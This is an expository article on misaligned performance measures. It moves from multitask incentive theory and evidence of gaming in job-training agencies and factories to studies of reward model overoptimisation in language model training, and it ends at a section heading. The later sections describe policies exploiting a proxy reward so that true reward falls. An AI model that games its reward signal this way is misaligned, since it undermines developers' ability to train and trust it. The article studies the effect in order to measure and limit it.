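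Here c₁₁ and c₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises as the agent does more of it, and c₁₂ is how much one more unit of one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The formula applies only if the agent would do some of the unmeasured task without being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that he would, because people do not dislike every hour of work.

Suppose the professor enjoys some research and some teaching, is risk-neutral, and has c₁₁ = c₂₂ = 1 and c₁₂ = k. With p = (1, 0), the formula gives b* = 3 − 4k. The best rate is 3 when k is zero, as above, but falls to 1 at k = ½ and to zero at k = ¾. Each extra unit of research that the pay induces reduces teaching by k units, so at k = ¾ the university gains 3 from the research and loses 3 from the teaching. The change in effort is then proportional to (1, −¾), which is at right angles to v. The best rate is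 therefore zero exactly when the cosine between v and the change in effort is zero, rather than the cosine between v and p.

If k is above ¾, the university would want to deduct pay for each publication. But Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a negative rate doesn't work when the agent can freely lower his measured performance, as the professor could by leaving papers unpublished. The university then does best to pay nothing for publications, however accurately it can count them.

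Their strongest result concerns a homeowner who hires a contractor. She can measure whether the work is finished on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The best contract is a fixed fee, even if the contractor is risk-neutral, under three conditions:

- His cost depends only on his total hours, so an hour of care costs him exactly as much as an hour of speed.
- He is willing to work up to some number of hours for the fixed fee alone.
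- The unmeasured part is essential, in that the job is worth nothing without it.

Under a fixed fee, the contractor does not mind how he divides his time between speed and care, so he will follow the homeowner's instructions. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour spent on care, so he puts all his time into speed and the job is worth nothing. A penalty for speed would make him neglect speed altogether and work fewer hours.

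The third condition matters a good deal. Suppose instead that an hour of care is worth 4 and an hour of speed 3, and that the contractor gladly works 8 hours, but working a longer total of t hours costs him ½(t − 8)². With a fixed fee he can spend all 8 hours on care, for a surplus of 32. A tiny bonus moves those hours to speed and lowers the surplus to about 24. Raising the bonus to 3 gets him to work 11 hours, but the surplus is then 28.5, still less than with the fixed fee. If he gladly worked only 4 hours, the fixed fee would yield 16 and a bonus of 3 would yield 16.5. The homeowner should therefore choose either no bonus or the full rate of 3, depending on how many hours he gladly works, because any bonus in between loses the care and gets less extra work than the full rate would.

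Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss remedies that don't change the measure. An employer can restrict outside activities, which makes neglecting the unmeasured work less tempting. She can also put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. This improves the alignment in the first job, because the measure now covers most of what she wants from that worker, so the job can have strong incentives.

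### Combining several measures

A principal with several measures can set a piece rate on each, and the agent responds to the sum of the measures weighted by those rates. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, uses Feltham and Xie's 1994 solution to this problem. If the agent is risk-neutral and his tasks do not interact, the best weights bring the weighted sum of the measures' vectors as close as possible to v. Meng and Tian (2011), in *Multi-task Incentive Contract and Performance Measurement with Multidimensional Types*, observe that these weights are the coefficients from a regression of v on several vectors instead of one.

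Let the university use both of its measures, (4, 3) and (5, 0). Both favour research compared with v = (3, 4), and yet together they can reproduce v exactly:

$$\tfrac43\,(4,3)-\tfrac{7}{15}\,(5,0)=(3,4).$$

The rate on the broader measure rises from 0.96 to 1.33. The rate on publications would be 0.6 if they were the university's only measure, but it becomes negative because the contract now uses publications to subtract the excess research from the broader measure. The professor reaches the first-best if he cannot hide his papers. The overall incentive is stronger because alignment has improved.

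The result changes if he dislikes risk. The table again uses ρσ² = 25 and assumes the two measures have independent noise of equal variance.

| Measures used | Rate on (4, 3) | Rate on (5, 0) | Alignment of the sum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) alone, no risk | 0.96 | none | 0.96 | 11.52 |
| Both, no risk | 1.33 | −0.47 | 1 | 12.5 |
| (4, 3) alone, with risk | 0.48 | none | 0.96 | 5.76 |
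| Both, with risk | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 6.11 |

When risk matters, the best combination of measures is less aligned with true value than the broader measure alone. The university adds publications because averaging two noisy measures reduces the professor's exposure to luck. *Balancing Performance Measures* (Datar, Kulp and Lambert, 2001) describes this trade-off between risk and the alignment of the overall measure. It also finds that even a perfectly aligned measure does not necessarily deserve more weight when it becomes more sensitive to the agent's actions.

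Thiele shows that having as many independent measures as tasks is enough to induce the first-best allocation. Fewer can suffice if some combination of them points in the direction of v. A company's scorecard might achieve this with a mix of financial figures and customer surveys. Budde's 2007 paper points out a weakness of such a scorecard. If none of its measures is redundant, the contract needs all of them. A court can verify accounts more easily than a customer survey, and if the company has to leave the survey out, no combination of the remaining measures points in the direction of v.

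### Bonuses that depend on judgement

A manager can often see that an employee has done well without being able to prove it to a court. The firm can promise a bonus based on the manager's judgement, but nobody can force it to pay. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) studies when such a promise is credible. The firm keeps its promise only if the future value of being trusted exceeds what it would save by not paying. Once it loses that trust, it has to rely on objective measures alone.

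Suppose the university can judge the professor's true value each year and promises him a bonus equal to it, with a salary low enough that the university keeps the surplus. He then works at the first-best level and earns a bonus of 25. If the university refuses to pay, it saves 25 once but afterwards has to use its best objective measure. If that measure is publications, the surplus would fall from 12.5 to 4.5, a loss of 8 a year. At an interest rate of 10% that loss is worth 80, so the university pays the bonus. With the broader measure, (4, 3), the loss would be only 0.98 a year, worth 9.8, so the university would break its promise. The professor foresees this, so the university has to use the objective measure from the start. In this example, having a better objective measure lowers the surplus from 12.5 to 11.52.

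Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model: when objective measures are close enough to perfect, no promise of this kind is feasible. But they also find that a more accurate objective measure sometimes leads the firm to put more weight on judgement, because it makes the relationship more valuable and so gives the firm more to lose. The version published in 1994 adds that combining objective measures with judgement can be profitable when using either alone would not be.

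While the promise holds, the professor's incentives are stronger because they are better aligned. He faces a rate of 1 on true value instead of 0.6 on publications. But his written contract contains only a salary, so anyone who judged the university by its contracts would conclude that it gives no incentives.

### Choosing the agent as well as the contract

So far the principal has taken the agent as given. Thiele lets her choose among agents who find different tasks easy, and the best choice depends on both the work and the measures she has. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) let her choose among agents who want different things.

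In their model, a manager divides a fixed budget between two aims, such as profit and environmental performance. As in Baker's model, he knows more than the firm about how much a unit of spending will add to each aim and to each measure. He and the firm each have a preferred division of the budget, and he dislikes departing from his. The firm pays him a separate rate on each measure. If the measure of profit is good and the environmental one is poor, the firm pays more for profit so that he will act on what he knows about it. On average, he then spends too much of the budget on profit. Paying more for the environmental measure would encourage him to game it, so the firm does best to hire a manager who cares more about the environment than the firm does.

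To illustrate the size of this effect with their formulas, suppose the correlation between what spending adds to the measure and what it adds to the true aim is 0.9 for profit and 0.3 for the environment, and the other parameters are 1.

| Manager | Rate on profit | Rate on environmental measure | Average tilt towards profit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the firm's preferences | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.10 of the budget | 1.195 |
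| Best choice for the firm | 0.375 | 0.225 | none | 1.2025 |

The second manager's bias exactly offsets the tilt his pay creates. The gain is modest because a manager who shared the firm's preferences would already produce a surplus of 1 with no incentives. In the model, the firm also has no reason to hire a biased manager if he has no private knowledge, or if the measures are perfect or useless.

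Neither measure has improved in this example. The firm can tie pay more strongly to profit because the manager's own preferences now protect the environmental aim, and for the same reason it ties pay even less to the environmental measure. Chaigneau and Sahuguet suggest that this could explain why some companies claim to have environmental goals but hardly pay their executives for meeting them, a practice that critics have called window dressing.

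## Do organisations weaken incentives when measures are misaligned?

A company that ties little of its executives' pay to environmental results may be responding sensibly to a poor measure, or it may not care much about the environment. The pay contract looks the same either way. The claim that rewarding a misaligned measure diverts effort therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that organisations respond by tying pay less closely to such measures. The evidence is good for the first claim but much more limited for the second.

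### Job-training agencies

Some of the most detailed evidence on diverted effort comes from a US federal training programme for unemployed and disadvantaged workers under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). Local agencies provided the training and received extra money if they met standards based mainly on participants' jobs and wages. The training's true value was how much more participants earned than they would have earned without it. No administrative record contains that figure, but researchers could estimate it from a randomised evaluation of the programme.

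The most important early measure was the share of participants who had a job when they left the programme. An agency could report each participant's outcome on any day up to 90 days after training ended. In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke work out that an agency's best strategy was to report a participant on the first day she had a job, and to wait until the 90th day for anyone who still had none. Agencies behaved much like this, and the delay raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

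Delaying reports could be harmless if it took no resources and every agency did it to the same extent, because the government could raise the standard by 11 points to compensate. Courty and Marschke found that training raised earnings by less in the agencies that made more use of these timing strategies. They inferred that the strategies used up staff time and money. That is plausible, although a badly run agency might both train people poorly and spend more time on its paperwork.

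The shape of the reward caused a different problem. An agency earned its award if its employment rate for the year was above a fixed standard, so near the end of the year it had a reason to delay reporting some people. Suppose the standard is 60%, the agency has already reported 100 people, and another 20 have finished training without finding a job. The best number of those 20 for the agency to report before the year ends depends on how many of the first 100 found jobs.

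| Employed among the first 100 | Report now | Rate for the year | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | 62.5% | The agency meets the standard even with all 20 |
| 66 | 10 | 60% | One more would lose the award |
| 55 | 20 | 45.8% | The award is lost anyway, so next year can start clean |

Courty and Marschke found this pattern too. Agencies reported unemployed people sooner when their own results were far above or far below the standard than when they were close to it. Agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less. A linear reward would have removed the year-end problem, for the reason Holmström gives about the salesperson with a monthly target, but agencies would still have had a reason to wait up to 90 days before reporting an unemployed person, in case that person found a job.

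Critics worried most about cream skimming, in which the agencies enrol people who would do well anyway. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of finding a job without training and an 85% chance with it, while another has a 30% chance without training and a 50% chance with it. If only one place is left, an agency that wants a high employment rate will take the first applicant, although training would raise the second applicant's chances by four times as much.

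Several studies found that programme managers preferred applicants who were ready for work. Courty and Marschke note that this doesn't establish distortion without evidence on how the measured outcomes relate to the gains, because those applicants might also have gained the most. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith examined this relation in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (2011), and they conclude in *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* that the standards in use do not predict long-run gains. If there is no relation, an agency that picks the applicants with the best job prospects does about as well for the programme as one that picks at random. This is much worse than picking those who would benefit most, but better than picking those who would benefit least.

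### Comparing a measure before and after it is rewarded

Usually the researcher cannot see what agents are doing to raise a measure. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, therefore propose a test that does not require it. First estimate how strongly the measure is associated with true value while nobody is paid for it. Then attach a reward and estimate the association again. If the measure is distorted, agents will now raise it in ways that do not raise true value, and some of the differences between their scores will reflect how much of this they do. The association should therefore weaken. (The correlation between proxy and gold reward can fall in a similar way when a model is optimised.)

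Suppose the value each agency produces equals its quality, which has a variance of 4 across agencies. The measure is quality plus luck, and luck has a variance of 1, so the correlation between measure and value is 0.89. The table shows several things that might happen once the government rewards the measure.

| Response to the reward | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Every agency inflates the measure by the same amount | 0.89 |
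| Agencies inflate it by different amounts (variance 4, unrelated to quality) | 0.67 |
| The same, and each unit of inflation costs half a unit of value | 0.30 |
| Nobody inflates it, but weak agencies improve, so the variance of quality falls to 1 | 0.71 |

The test works as intended in the second and third rows. In the first row it misses the distortion, because shifting all the scores equally doesn't change the correlation. Courty and Marschke's claim in their 2011 chapter that the correlation should fall after any kind of unintended response is therefore a little too broad. The last row is a false positive. The reward worked as intended, but the correlation still fell because the agencies became more alike in quality, so luck accounted for a larger share of the differences between their scores.

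Courty and Marschke applied the test to a change around 1990, when the programme began to reward jobs and earnings three months after participants left rather than on the day they left. They found some evidence of distortion, which *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Sloof and van Praag, 2015) describes as weak. The new measure was probably better than the old one, since an agency could no longer succeed just by choosing a convenient date for participants to leave. But agencies could still help people keep a job until the day of the check, for example by paying for their transport, and provide less of the training that would have raised their earnings for longer.

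Sloof and van Praag used the same test on company executives. Economic value added (EVA) is a consulting firm's version of residual income, which is profit minus a charge for the capital that the company uses. Some listed US companies began to base their top executives' pay on it, mostly in the mid-1990s. Sloof and van Praag compared the change in the association at these companies with the change at others, because the economy changed over the same years and the companies that adopted EVA may have been unusual to begin with. If the association fell from 0.6 to 0.4 in companies that adopted EVA and from 0.6 to 0.5 in the rest, for instance, only the extra drop of 0.1 would be evidence against the measure.

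They concluded that EVA is distorted and that executives game it. Their comparison accounts for a general change in the economy, but not for the possibility in the last row of the table. If EVA itself improved weak companies, the improvement would occur only among companies that had adopted it. They also had to calculate residual income from published accounts because the consulting firm's adjustments were opaque, so their test can detect gaming only if it shows up in those accounts.

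### Quantity and quality in Chinese factories

An experiment can avoid most of these problems if the researchers observe the part of the work that the employer does not pay for. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment in Chinese factories. Managers could see how much each worker produced, but not the quality of the work. The researchers introduced a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. They collected more than 2,200 observations on 126 workers.

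Some workers had a flat base wage and others already earned a piece rate. Among those on a flat wage, the bonus greatly increased quantity and sharply reduced quality. Among those on a piece rate, quantity rose only a little and quality did not change. Hong and colleagues later published a version that reports the trade-off more cautiously, as statistically significant only for workers on a flat wage.

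In the linear model with quadratic costs, an extra yuan per piece changes a worker's effort by the same amount whatever his previous piece rate. In these two groups, however, a first incentive for quantity apparently mattered much more than an increase in an existing one. Perhaps the workers already on piece rates had given up most of the care they were willing to give up. If so, the absence of further damage to their work is not evidence in favour of piece rates.

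The experiment shows that effort moved from quality to quantity. Whether the bonus was a mistake also depends on how much the extra pieces and defects were worth to the factory, and many studies of diverted effort don't weigh gains against losses in this way. Heckman and colleagues review a case from Chicago's public schools, where reading and mathematics scores rose sharply after the city began to hold schools accountable for them. Teachers also shifted time away from science and social studies and placed more children in special education. Somebody who cares mainly about reading might accept those changes. A rare study that weighs the gains against the losses looked at public report cards for US health care providers. It found that providers began to avoid sicker patients and that the report cards made patients worse off overall.

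### Weaker pay, and two possible reasons for it

Testing whether organisations weaken incentives when a measure is poor requires comparing pay across jobs in which performance is easier or harder to measure. Erin Anderson's *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* makes this comparison for electronics sales, using data from 13 component manufacturers in 159 US sales districts. A manufacturer could sell through independent representatives, who were paid on commission, or through its own employees, whom it could supervise. The harder it was to evaluate a salesperson's performance, the more likely the manufacturer was to use employees. Anderson interprets this as replacing commission with surveillance.

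The theory of misaligned measures would predict that manufacturers avoid commission when performance is hard to evaluate, but so would the older theory of risk. Performance may be hard to evaluate because sales depend on luck, or because sales figures leave out the advice that brings a customer back next year. Also, an employee whose manager watches him may have strong incentives even if little of his pay depends on what he sells.

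Firms don't seem to reliably weaken incentives when results depend more on luck, so researchers can't estimate that effect first and attribute some of what remains to misalignment. The economist Canice Prendergast pointed out in 2002 that most attempts to find a trade-off between risk and incentives had failed, and that pay often depended more on results where conditions were more uncertain. His explanation was that when a firm knows what its workers should do, it can tell them to do it and check that they have. If a sales manager knows that one customer is always the best to visit, she only has to ask whether the salesperson went. When the best customer changes from week to week, she has to leave the choice to the salesperson, so she pays him for sales to give him a reason to choose well.

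Baker's model supports the same conclusion. Sales vary partly because of luck and partly because of conditions the salesperson can see and respond to, which economists sometimes call volatility. Unlike more luck, more volatility can either raise or lower the best piece rate, even for a salesperson who does not mind risk. Doubling both standard deviations raises the best piece rate from 1.08 to 1.26 in the earlier example with perfectly correlated marginal products, but lowers it from 0.8 to 0.38 in Baker's own example, where the correlation is −1.

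A researcher who knows only that sales vary more in one district than in another therefore cannot tell which district should have the higher commission. Failing to find an effect of risk also doesn't show that misalignment is what keeps incentives weak, because a strong effect of luck and an opposite effect of volatility could cancel out in the data.

Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2009), in *Performance measure properties and incentive system design*, come closer to separating the two causes. They studied the bonuses of managers at car dealerships and distinguished risk that managers can control from risk that they cannot. They also considered whether a measure distorts managers' behaviour and whether managers can manipulate it. Dealerships gave more weight to measures that did better on these properties, and less to measures that discouraged cooperation or encouraged managers to think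 only of the short term. When the measure behind the main bonus was distorted or easy to manipulate, dealerships were more likely to add a second or third bonus based on a measure that offset the problem.

This is probably the most direct support for the claim that organisations pay less for misaligned measures. But it concerns the weight on each measure rather than the overall strength of a manager's incentives. The university in the earlier example could use its two measures to strengthen the professor's incentives overall, even though the rate on publications fell from 0.6 to below zero. A dealership might likewise pay less for a distorted measure because it has found a good way to correct the distortion.

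### Choosing the measure and the pay together

Comparisons between organisations have a further weakness, because each organisation chooses its measures and its pay together. A firm that has only very poor measures available may pay a salary instead of a bonus, so it is missing from samples of bonus plans. The firms that remain have fairly good measures, so these samples contain too few of the cases in which misalignment should matter most.

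The reward itself can also lower the correlation between the measure and true value, as the before-and-after test suggests. If two departments use the same measure under the same conditions but only one ties pay to it, the correlation in the numerical example above might be 0.89 without the reward and 0.67 with it. Someone comparing the departments might conclude that organisations pay most for their worst measures, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Measuring the correlation before introducing the reward doesn't solve the problem, because agents don't yet have a reason to show how they could inflate the measure.

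Koning and Heinrich (2013) report that the side effects of performance-based contracts for social services have led to a retreat from such incentives in some settings. These contracts are with organisations, many of which can bear risk more easily than a single employee can, so misalignment seems a likelier reason for the retreat than noise in the measure. But other governments were strengthening them, and by 2011 Australia and the Netherlands had introduced contracts that made payment depend entirely on performance.

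The US training programme, JTPA, mostly kept its incentives and changed what it measured. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe a process of trial and error in which the federal agency set a measure, local managers learned how to game it, and the agency revised it. JTPA's successor waited six months before it checked whether people had jobs, and for a time it also compared participants' earnings before and after training. The earnings comparison looks closer to true value, but people tend to enter training just after their earnings have dropped, so on average their earnings would have risen again even if the training had been useless.

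Officials can also be wrong about which measure is misaligned. In its early years, JTPA judged agencies partly on how little they spent for each person who found a job. Officials came to believe that this discouraged longer training and dropped the measure. Agencies then offered more classroom vocational training, as intended. Marschke found in 2002 that this reduced the programme's effect on earnings, because classroom vocational training was the most expensive of the main kinds of training and raised earnings the least. The cost measure had steered agencies away from it, and the successor programme brought cost measures back.

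## What happens to gold reward as a proxy is optimised harder

An organisation can rarely raise an incentive step by step, keep the measure fixed, and observe the true value at each step. Researchers who train language models can do this if they treat a reward model's score as the true value. Many later experiments follow the design that Gao and colleagues used in 2022.

### The rise and the fall

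Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses written by a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy, with best-of-n sampling and separately with reinforcement learning. They scaled gold reward so that the base policy's average is zero and one unit is a standard deviation.

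One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n sampling against a small proxy of 12 million parameters returned these answers as n grew:

| n | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
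| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

On a single question, the gold reward jumps about as the number of samples increases. In one case, the chosen answer was right with ten samples but wrong with a hundred. Averaged over many questions, the gold reward follows a smooth curve that rises, levels off and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues describe the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Their formulas for the gold reward are

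$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\text{fit}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\text{fit}}\log d).$$

They estimate α and β_fit from the data, separately for each method. Roughly speaking, α describes how fast gold reward rises at first, and β_fit describes how quickly the gains wear off. They attribute α mainly to regressional Goodhart and β_fit mainly to extremal Goodhart. β_fit is a property of the curve, unlike the optimisation pressure β, which helps determine how far along the curve the policy goes.

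The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2β_fit d, so the gold reward peaks at

$$d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta_{\text{fit}}},\qquad\text{where it equals}\qquad \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta_{\text{fit}}}.$$

(One caption in the paper gives α/(2β_fit) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β_fit log d − β_fit, and the peak is at

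$$d=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta_{\text{fit}}}-1\right),\qquad\text{where the gold reward is } \beta_{\text{fit}}\,d.$$

Suppose α is 1 and β_fit is 0.25 in a best-of-n experiment. Gold reward then peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and about 150 samples, for a gain of one standard deviation. A better proxy, with β_fit at 0.2, moves the peak to about 1,400 samples and raises the gain to 1.25 standard deviations. In both cases, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the decline is slower, and the gain reaches zero at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance.

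The best-of-n formula passed a fairly demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of n up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10, and the results followed the curve. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right close to the base policy, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

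### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β_fit under both methods, and β_fit changed smoothly enough with size that Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given proxy size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger reward model came from the gains in gold reward wearing off more slowly. This can make a large difference because β_fit appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. With α at 1, lowering β_fit from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

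More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced the later decline, but the coefficients did not follow as regular a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

Gao and colleagues compared their usual policy with a larger one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Two sizes are limited evidence, but they suggest that the safe amount of optimisation depends more on the reward model than on the policy it trains.

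Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the optimisation pressure β was infinite in principle, and in practice the policy kept moving away from the base policy for as long as training lasted. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, the policy settled at a smaller KL divergence, but its gold reward matched that of an unpenalised run at the same divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and the algorithm they used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), already limits how much the policy changes at each step. If the result holds more widely, the penalty weight and the length of training are two ways to choose a stopping point on the curve.

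That stopping point does not carry over from one method to another. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n sampling, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

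A developer can also replace the proxy from time to time, as the officials of the US job-training programme did with their measures once local managers had learned to game them. Gao and colleagues calculate what happens if developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model k times at equal distances. If the coefficients stay the same each time, the gold reward becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\text{fit}}\log d+\beta_{\text{fit}}\log k),$$

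and both the peak's distance and its height are k times as large. This is an extrapolation from the fitted curve, and they expect it to fail when k is large.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question that Gao and colleagues left untidy: how far should one optimise against a proxy trained on M comparisons? They start from a simple model. There are very many possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from the base policy, its expected gain in gold reward is at most

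$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound has two parts because either the allowed movement or the amount of data can limit the gain. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by δ requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/(2σ²), so even with a perfect proxy, a KL divergence of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The limit from the data depends on how many responses they cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses to the prompt, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly with their number, from an average of about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean with 100 draws to about 3.85 with 10,000.

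K should therefore grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one adds nothing to the bound. Developers won't usually know p, but they can still tell how to change the budget, because doubling the number of comparisons adds log 2, or about 0.7, to the useful KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, this means doubling n. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies that nearly reach the bound, with √M in place of M inside the logarithm, so the guaranteed budget grows only half as fast as the upper limit.

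The bound explains why gold reward has a ceiling but not why it declines. If the proxy were always the best estimate of gold reward given the data, optimising it harder could not lower expected gold reward in this model, so real proxies are evidently worse estimates.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 user prompts, a language model wrote 600 responses, which they divided into 300 pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n, and then checked which function of M fitted these peaks best. The results for the smallest proxy were:

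| Peak gold reward grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Growth is clearly not proportional to M, the number of comparisons, or to √M. It is harder to tell √log M from log M, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, but √log M fit significantly better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. Either way, the returns to data are low, since 500 times as many comparisons make √log M only 1.4 times as large.

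These fits concern the height of the peak. The rule for K comes from the theory, and the experiments support it only indirectly. The search also stopped at n = 8,192, where K is about 8, so it would understate the peak of any proxy whose gold reward was still rising there. However, the pattern seems fairly robust to the model's assumptions. Gold rewards were not quite normal in the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely, and each had a longer tail of low rewards. They also replaced best-of-n with the solution of the KL-penalised objective, approximated on the same 8,192 responses, and obtained nearly the same fits.

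In a further test they added noise to the labels. The simulated annotator now preferred the response with the higher gold reward with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) rather than every time, where Δ is the difference in gold reward. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The R² for the smallest proxy fell only to 0.951, now slightly below the 0.954 for log M.

The pattern can survive even when a third of the labels are wrong. Errors are most common when two responses have similar gold rewards, which is where they matter least. If the responses differ by 0.5 in gold reward, the label is wrong 38% of the time, and if they differ by 3, it is wrong 5% of the time. With enough comparisons, random errors of this kind average out. However, a good fit shows only that the curve kept its shape, and noise could still lower the gold reward at every M. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with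 human labels or by training a policy.

### Does accuracy predict the result?

A developer choosing between reward models would like to know which is best before optimising against any of them. The usual guide is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people, or a gold model, prefer. In the simplest case accuracy would be all one needs. If the proxy is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both are normal, then

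$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

where r is the proxy–gold correlation. An accuracy of 75% then corresponds to r = 0.71, and each unit of proxy reward brings r², or half a unit, of gold reward. Two reward models with the same accuracy would do equally well, and gold reward would never fall.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how closely this holds in practice. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. For each proxy, they measured the gold reward gained by optimising it, as a share of the gold reward that optimising the gold model directly would have gained. The correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO.

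When Wen and colleagues scored five responses per prompt, accuracy and the proxy–gold correlation ranked the outcomes about equally well (rank correlations of 0.66 for both under best-of-n, and 0.69 and 0.67 under PPO). Proxies of similar accuracy could also behave quite differently under heavy optimisation. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell whichever proxy they used, while with another it fell for almost all of them.

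Outcomes on real tasks show a sharper contrast between the two methods. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it and used each to choose the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. They then used PPO to train the language model Tulu against 17 of the reward models, four of which appear below. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the last column. Those tasks differ somewhat from the ones in the column before it.

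| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Llama model | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built from Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built from Tulu, trained with a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built from Tulu, lowest benchmark score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 at picking among 16 responses, yet training against it hardly improved Tulu. Training against a reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark worked far better. Malik and colleagues conclude that for reinforcement learning the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. It is less clear why lineage matters so much. They found that reward models slightly favour the phrasing of the language model they were built from, and perhaps a long training run can exploit a bias that hardly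 affects a choice among 16 responses.

In their results, the correlation between the benchmark score and the result after PPO also depends heavily on which reward models are included. It is 0.72 across all 17, but −0.72 without the three weakest, which Malik and colleagues included as examples of bad reward models. Accuracy is useful for identifying a reward model that nobody should use, but it did not help to choose among the others here. The nine decent reward models from Tulu's own lineage had benchmark scores from 50 to 69, and all led to nearly the same result.

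Studies from 2026 mostly report weak correlations between reward model scores on benchmarks and the results of reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026), which examined reward models that write out reasons before they judge, gives correlations between 0.22 and 0.38 for accuracy on three benchmarks. On one of these, all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, so accuracy varied too little to predict much. A score that also checks the reasons had a correlation of 0.95 on the same benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect the preferences of individual users, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two older benchmarks had correlations of 0.14 or below. But these coefficients are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the comparison covered only six reward models. If so, a correlation of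 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

### Scale, speed and harmless errors

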